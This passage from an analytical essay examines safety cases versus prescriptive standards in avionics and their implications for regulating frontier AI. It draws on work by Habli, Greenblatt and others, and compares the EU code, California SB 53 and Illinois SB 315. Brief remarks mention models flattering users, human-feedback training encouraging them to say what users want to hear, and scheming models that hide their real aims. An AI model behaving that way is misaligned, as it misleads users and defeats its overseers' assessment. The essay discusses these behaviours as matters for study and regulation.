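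In the 2021 paper, Habli and colleagues call the empirical evidence for safety cases "weak" and describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They reject criticisms that assume developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They warn that the field faces "a crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence. Habli and Hawkins, who both worked on the 2013 study, are themselves advocates of safety cases.

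They also change the question to how a safety case compares with a rival method, because a safety case always costs money that a company could spend on other safety work. They sketch a study of airborne software that compares a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the ordinary records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see which one best helped engineers understand and control the software's contribution to hazards. They would then count the safety events that the software caused over five years of operation. The results might well depend on how novel the system was.

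Habli and colleagues concede that such a study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. They recommend starting with observations of single projects, which would be more practical because managers are unlikely to let a team do the same assurance work twice. Serious failures of airborne software are so rare that five years of operation might not show a difference between the three methods, in which case the study would depend mostly on its findings about engineers' understanding.

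Prescriptive standards have no better evidence behind them. Graydon and Holloway find "little compelling evidence" that standards for safety-critical software are effective overall. Aviation's excellent safety record, which defenders often cite, might reflect careful developers who both follow the standards and build safe software. Several participants in a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety, which is hard to do because accidents are rare, the standards have changed over the years, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older aircraft may work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

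Part of the difficulty is that a standard could work in several ways. It might reduce uncertainty about whether software is safe, prevent particular known mistakes, or keep out incompetent developers. It might also give certifiers the power to refuse approval until a developer adopts a safer design. Even a vague standard could save lives this way if the certifiers had good judgement. A study of one of these effects could easily miss the others.

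The evidence is weak on both sides, but some changes are riskier than others. Graydon and Holloway caution that nobody knows which part of the present system keeps aircraft safe, so a seemingly harmless change in practice could disrupt it. That is a reason to add a safety argument to DO-178C before letting developers use one to drop any of its objectives.

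## What the dispute implies for regulating AI

The 2013 study does not mention AI. Its braking software follows rules that engineers wrote and a reviewer can read. Habli's later papers extend the case for safety arguments to systems that learn their behaviour from data.

### What machine learning does to the evidence

Under DO-178C, a reviewer can trace a requirement for the brakes to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise those lines. Suppose a manufacturer instead trains a neural network to spot obstacles on a taxiway from camera images. The network turns each image into an answer through layers of simple arithmetic, using perhaps millions of numbers called weights. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until most of the answers are right.

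Developers can still trace the code that does the arithmetic, but that code is short and generic, and could equally run a network that recognises cats. The two networks differ in their weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement to stop for a fuel truck. Test coverage is of little use to an assessor for the same reason. The arithmetic contains few decisions, so a handful of images might run every statement and even satisfy MC/DC without showing whether the network would detect a truck at dusk.

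Requirements are also harder to write. Engineers use machine learning to recognise trucks because they cannot write complete rules for what a truck looks like. The training examples partly replace a detailed specification, so an assessor has to ask whether they include enough rain, glare and unusual vehicles.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that established safety standards assume people closely control a system and its surroundings. When engineers automated part of a task, they often relied on human oversight as the main safeguard. Handing driving or diagnosis over to AI removes that safeguard. Even where a person stays in charge, the AI's reasoning may be opaque, or staff may not feel safe disagreeing with the system.

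Aviation regulators have responded mainly with new objectives. EASA set out "learning assurance" in guidance whose second issue appeared in 2024. It covers how developers manage data, train a model and check that it copes with new inputs. The FAA favoured an incremental approach in its 2024 AI roadmap and distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. Like DO-178C, EASA's approach relies on a list of objectives set in advance, though the objectives are different. York's criticism of DO-178C would therefore still apply, since a developer could show that it had managed its data well without explaining why that makes taxiing safe.

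### More argument where there is less precedent

Habli and colleagues' 2021 paper offers a way to decide how much explanation a system needs. It uses the McDermid Square, a diagram from the 2007 edition of the UK's Defence Standard 00-56. One side of the square represents how unfamiliar the problem is, and the other how unfamiliar the solution is. As either increases, the developer needs a more extensive argument, more evidence and more independent scrutiny. Maibaum and colleagues' distinction between normal and radical design supports the same approach, although they drew it to defend detailed standards.

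From the square, Habli and colleagues derive two hypotheses about airborne software:

- For rule-based wheel-braking software in a piloted airliner, a more rigorous and clearer argument has very little effect on how well engineers control the software's hazards or on the number of safety events.
- For software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously, a more rigorous and clearer argument ultimately reduces the number of safety events the software causes.

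They did not test either hypothesis, and they suggest a limit to the second because too much rigour could backfire. Formal mathematical notation might make it harder for engineers, managers and regulators to understand each other, and could hide doubts that are difficult to express in symbols.

The 2013 study used wheel-braking software to show the value of an explicit argument. The braking hypothesis is compatible with that study, because an argument can make the reasons for approval clearer without making familiar software safer. But if the hypothesis is right, the S18 was a poor test case for finding a practical benefit, and an autonomous system would have been a better one.

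Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, belongs in the most demanding corner of the square. The 2021 paper does not say so, but the BIG Argument repeats the principle that more critical, novel and uncertain systems need more detailed arguments, and applies its method to frontier models. Under this principle, assessors have had the least practice judging arguments for the systems that need the most detailed ones, a problem that Habli and colleagues do not dwell on.

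### The BIG Argument

BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. An integrated argument connects the technical claims with claims about the people and organisations that use the system. A grounded argument ties AI-specific measures, such as a model's accuracy, to hazards and safety requirements.

The structure, which the York team draws in GSN, has four parts:

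| Part of the argument | What it has to justify |
|---|---|
| AI ethics | How the developer traded safety off against other principles, and why the people affected should accept the result |
| AI system safety | How the wider system controls its hazards, for instance through backups, monitoring and human oversight |
| Purpose-specific model | Why the training data, test data and performance measures suit one task, such as identifying pedestrians |
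| General-purpose model | What risks a broadly capable model's abilities create, and what tests, audits and attempts to defeat its safeguards reveal about them |

Habli and colleagues illustrate the connections with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose pressure is already high. The developers can penalise the model during training whenever it does this. The safety case links the clinical claim to the training penalty, so if doctors change their view of when the drug is unnecessary, the developers know which part of the training to revisit. Engineers can still trace a hazard to the decisions meant to control it, even though they can no longer trace a requirement to a line of code.

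A general-purpose model fits this scheme less easily, because its developer does not know every setting where people will use it. Habli and colleagues discuss a threshold that Google DeepMind has used, which a model meets if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. They object that this mixes the model's abilities with facts about society, because harm also requires someone with bad intentions and the necessary materials. They want the safety argument to separate these elements, to make clear which safeguards belong in the model and which belong elsewhere.

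That division would require companies to cooperate. A hospital that builds a product on someone else's model needs the developer's evidence to complete its own safety case, and a regulator may have to make the developer share it. The BIG Argument explains how the parts of a safety case should fit together, but it does not yet show that separate organisations would supply compatible parts.

### What frontier developers leave out

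Several frontier developers have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published outline cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think this work uses the name and basic idea of safety cases but misses much of the method. They mainly object that it concentrates on deployment. Researchers typically test a finished model for dangerous abilities and, if they find none or can contain them, argue that it is safe to release.

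They reply that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. The equivalent decisions for a frontier model begin before training. Developers could, for example, remove material about weapons from the training data. They could also ask whether a new design would improve performance but make the model's written reasoning harder to follow.

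The comparison is weakened by a difference in understanding: aerospace engineers know how most design choices affect an engine, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. Safety arguments for frontier AI will therefore probably have to rely more on testing than those for engines do. They should still cover the earlier decisions, and a record of how the company built the model is more useful when the finished model is poorly understood.

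Feakins and colleagues also question how frontier AI researchers choose hazards. One influential framework counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But if a developer trains a model towards a subtly wrong goal, that same flaw might lead the model to flatter one user into a bad decision and to contribute to a disaster elsewhere. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so analysts should include the flaw before they know how large the harm will be.

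They sketch how a developer might handle a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. The analysis finds that the knowledge comes from the training data, which is too large to clean completely.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, while accepting that this method is imperfect.
3. It adds a further technique that trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering.
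4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains, including a side effect of human feedback, which can make models more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on the worst outcomes. If a model has even a tiny chance of ending civilisation, the severity seems infinite and no ordinary risk calculation works. For such cases they turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when going further would cost grossly more than it was worth. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction is worth any cost and the company could never stop. Someone still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

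### Standards without fixed arguments

Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into hard standards. Safety cases, they write, "are not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules", because an argument has to change with the system and its setting. But they also regard the lack of standards as a serious problem. Carmakers can take safety requirements from ISO 26262, an international standard that grades hazards by integrity level, while each frontier AI developer sets its own capability levels for triggering stronger safeguards. Feakins and colleagues would welcome industry standards for the hazards behind those capability levels, despite long-standing reservations about integrity levels in other industries.

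These positions are consistent if standards and arguments serve different purposes. A standard could specify how to test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, including who should do the testing, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The developer would then argue that the result and its other controls make this particular release acceptable. This division is an inference from the paper, but it closely matches the 2013 conclusion that compliance and argument complement each other.

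In 2013, however, Habli and his colleagues could add an argument to a mature standard, DO-178C. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, found "little clarity" about what safety cases for it would look like. A regulator that required safety arguments now would get them without the agreed tests that make evidence comparable between companies. If it waited for the standards, it might have no explicit account of why current models are acceptable.

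### Risk reports instead of safety cases

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that companies publish all the significant non-public information that would help an outsider estimate the risk of catastrophe. The report would cover misbehaviour by models, security failures, broken commitments and interviews with staff, but it would not have to conclude how large the risk is.

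One of his reasons is the risk of confirmation bias, which Leveson also stressed. He adds that a company would probably release its model even if it could not make a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a flattering one. In his January 2025 post *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he also doubted that companies could meet a demanding standard within four years. They would have to protect very powerful models from the most capable governments and find enough evidence to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims.

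Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the deployment-focused version, which they also reject. This answers his complaint about method but not his complaint about incentives, because a company that will release the model regardless can misuse a well-designed method as easily as a poor one.

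Some evidence suggests that writing a safety case can sharpen a developer's thinking. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker whose team had spent more than two years on such cases said that writing one for a real deployment changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". The team had to establish what security it had and what evidence it had about the model's inner workings. This is one team's account of its own work, like the avionics developers' comments on the York templates.

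Greenblatt considers a serious objection to his proposal. Evidence about frontier AI will often be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Under a safety case regime, a lack of evidence counts against release, but readers of a risk report may take it as reassurance. He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, and thinks companies should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. He adds that they should perhaps include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. His disagreement with Habli is therefore largely about which document should come first and who should write it.

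Both documents need readers who can assess them. The 2021 paper by Habli and colleagues lists an imbalance of skills between developers and assessors among the known weaknesses of safety cases. The imbalance is probably worse in frontier AI, where companies have the models, the test results and many of the specialists. A regulator could receive a well-written safety case and be unable to tell which claim was weak. Greenblatt proposes that independent reviewers see the unredacted material, be able to request more, and say publicly whether the company has removed anything important. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report. A regulator could apply the same approach to safety cases.

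### What three sets of rules require

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, are statutes. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, and most of the duties compared here begin in 2028.

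| | EU code | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes methods? | Fixes the steps and requires methods that are at least state of the art, but leaves the choice to the company | No. The company describes its own approach | No. The company describes its own approach |
| Requires an argument that the risk is acceptable? | Yes, a "detailed justification" | No | No |
| Provides for independent review? | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | No required audit | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 |

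The EU code comes closest to York's combination. Companies must identify and analyse risks, decide which are acceptable and reduce the rest. They must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much safety margin they have allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report. The code also requires some assessment during development, which partly addresses the complaint about deployment. Like DO-178C, it allows alternative methods that achieve equal or better results.

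The EU's code of practice for AI models is much less exacting than aviation certification. A company may express its estimate of a risk as a single word, such as "moderate". It also sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's AI Office normally receives the company's report by the time the model goes on the market, but the code does not require the office's agreement for release. The Commission can act after release, and from August 2026 its powers include recalling a model.

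California's legislature chose to require disclosure. The official summary of *California SB 53* (2025) says that a large developer must write, follow and publish a framework that "describes how" it approaches matters such as catastrophic risk. The bill's text gives its purpose as "to create more transparency" and says that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. A developer can fully describe its approach without arguing that the approach is good enough.

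Illinois copied most of this and added the audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some hazards outside public deployment.

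The auditor, however, mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework and reports. The law requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, but not its original framework. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a framework whose danger thresholds were far too high. Prescriptive software certification has the same inductive gap between following a process and being safe.

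York's reasoning, applied to these rules, suggests that the Illinois auditor should have something like the EU's justification to examine, and that an independent reviewer should have to state whether the EU's justification is sound. This is an inference from the York work; Habli does not propose it in the papers discussed here. Such reviews would take time and skilled staff, and a weak one could make a bad argument seem credible. But Graydon and Holloway's caution about changing the present system in aviation applies less here, because frontier AI has no safety record like aviation's to protect.
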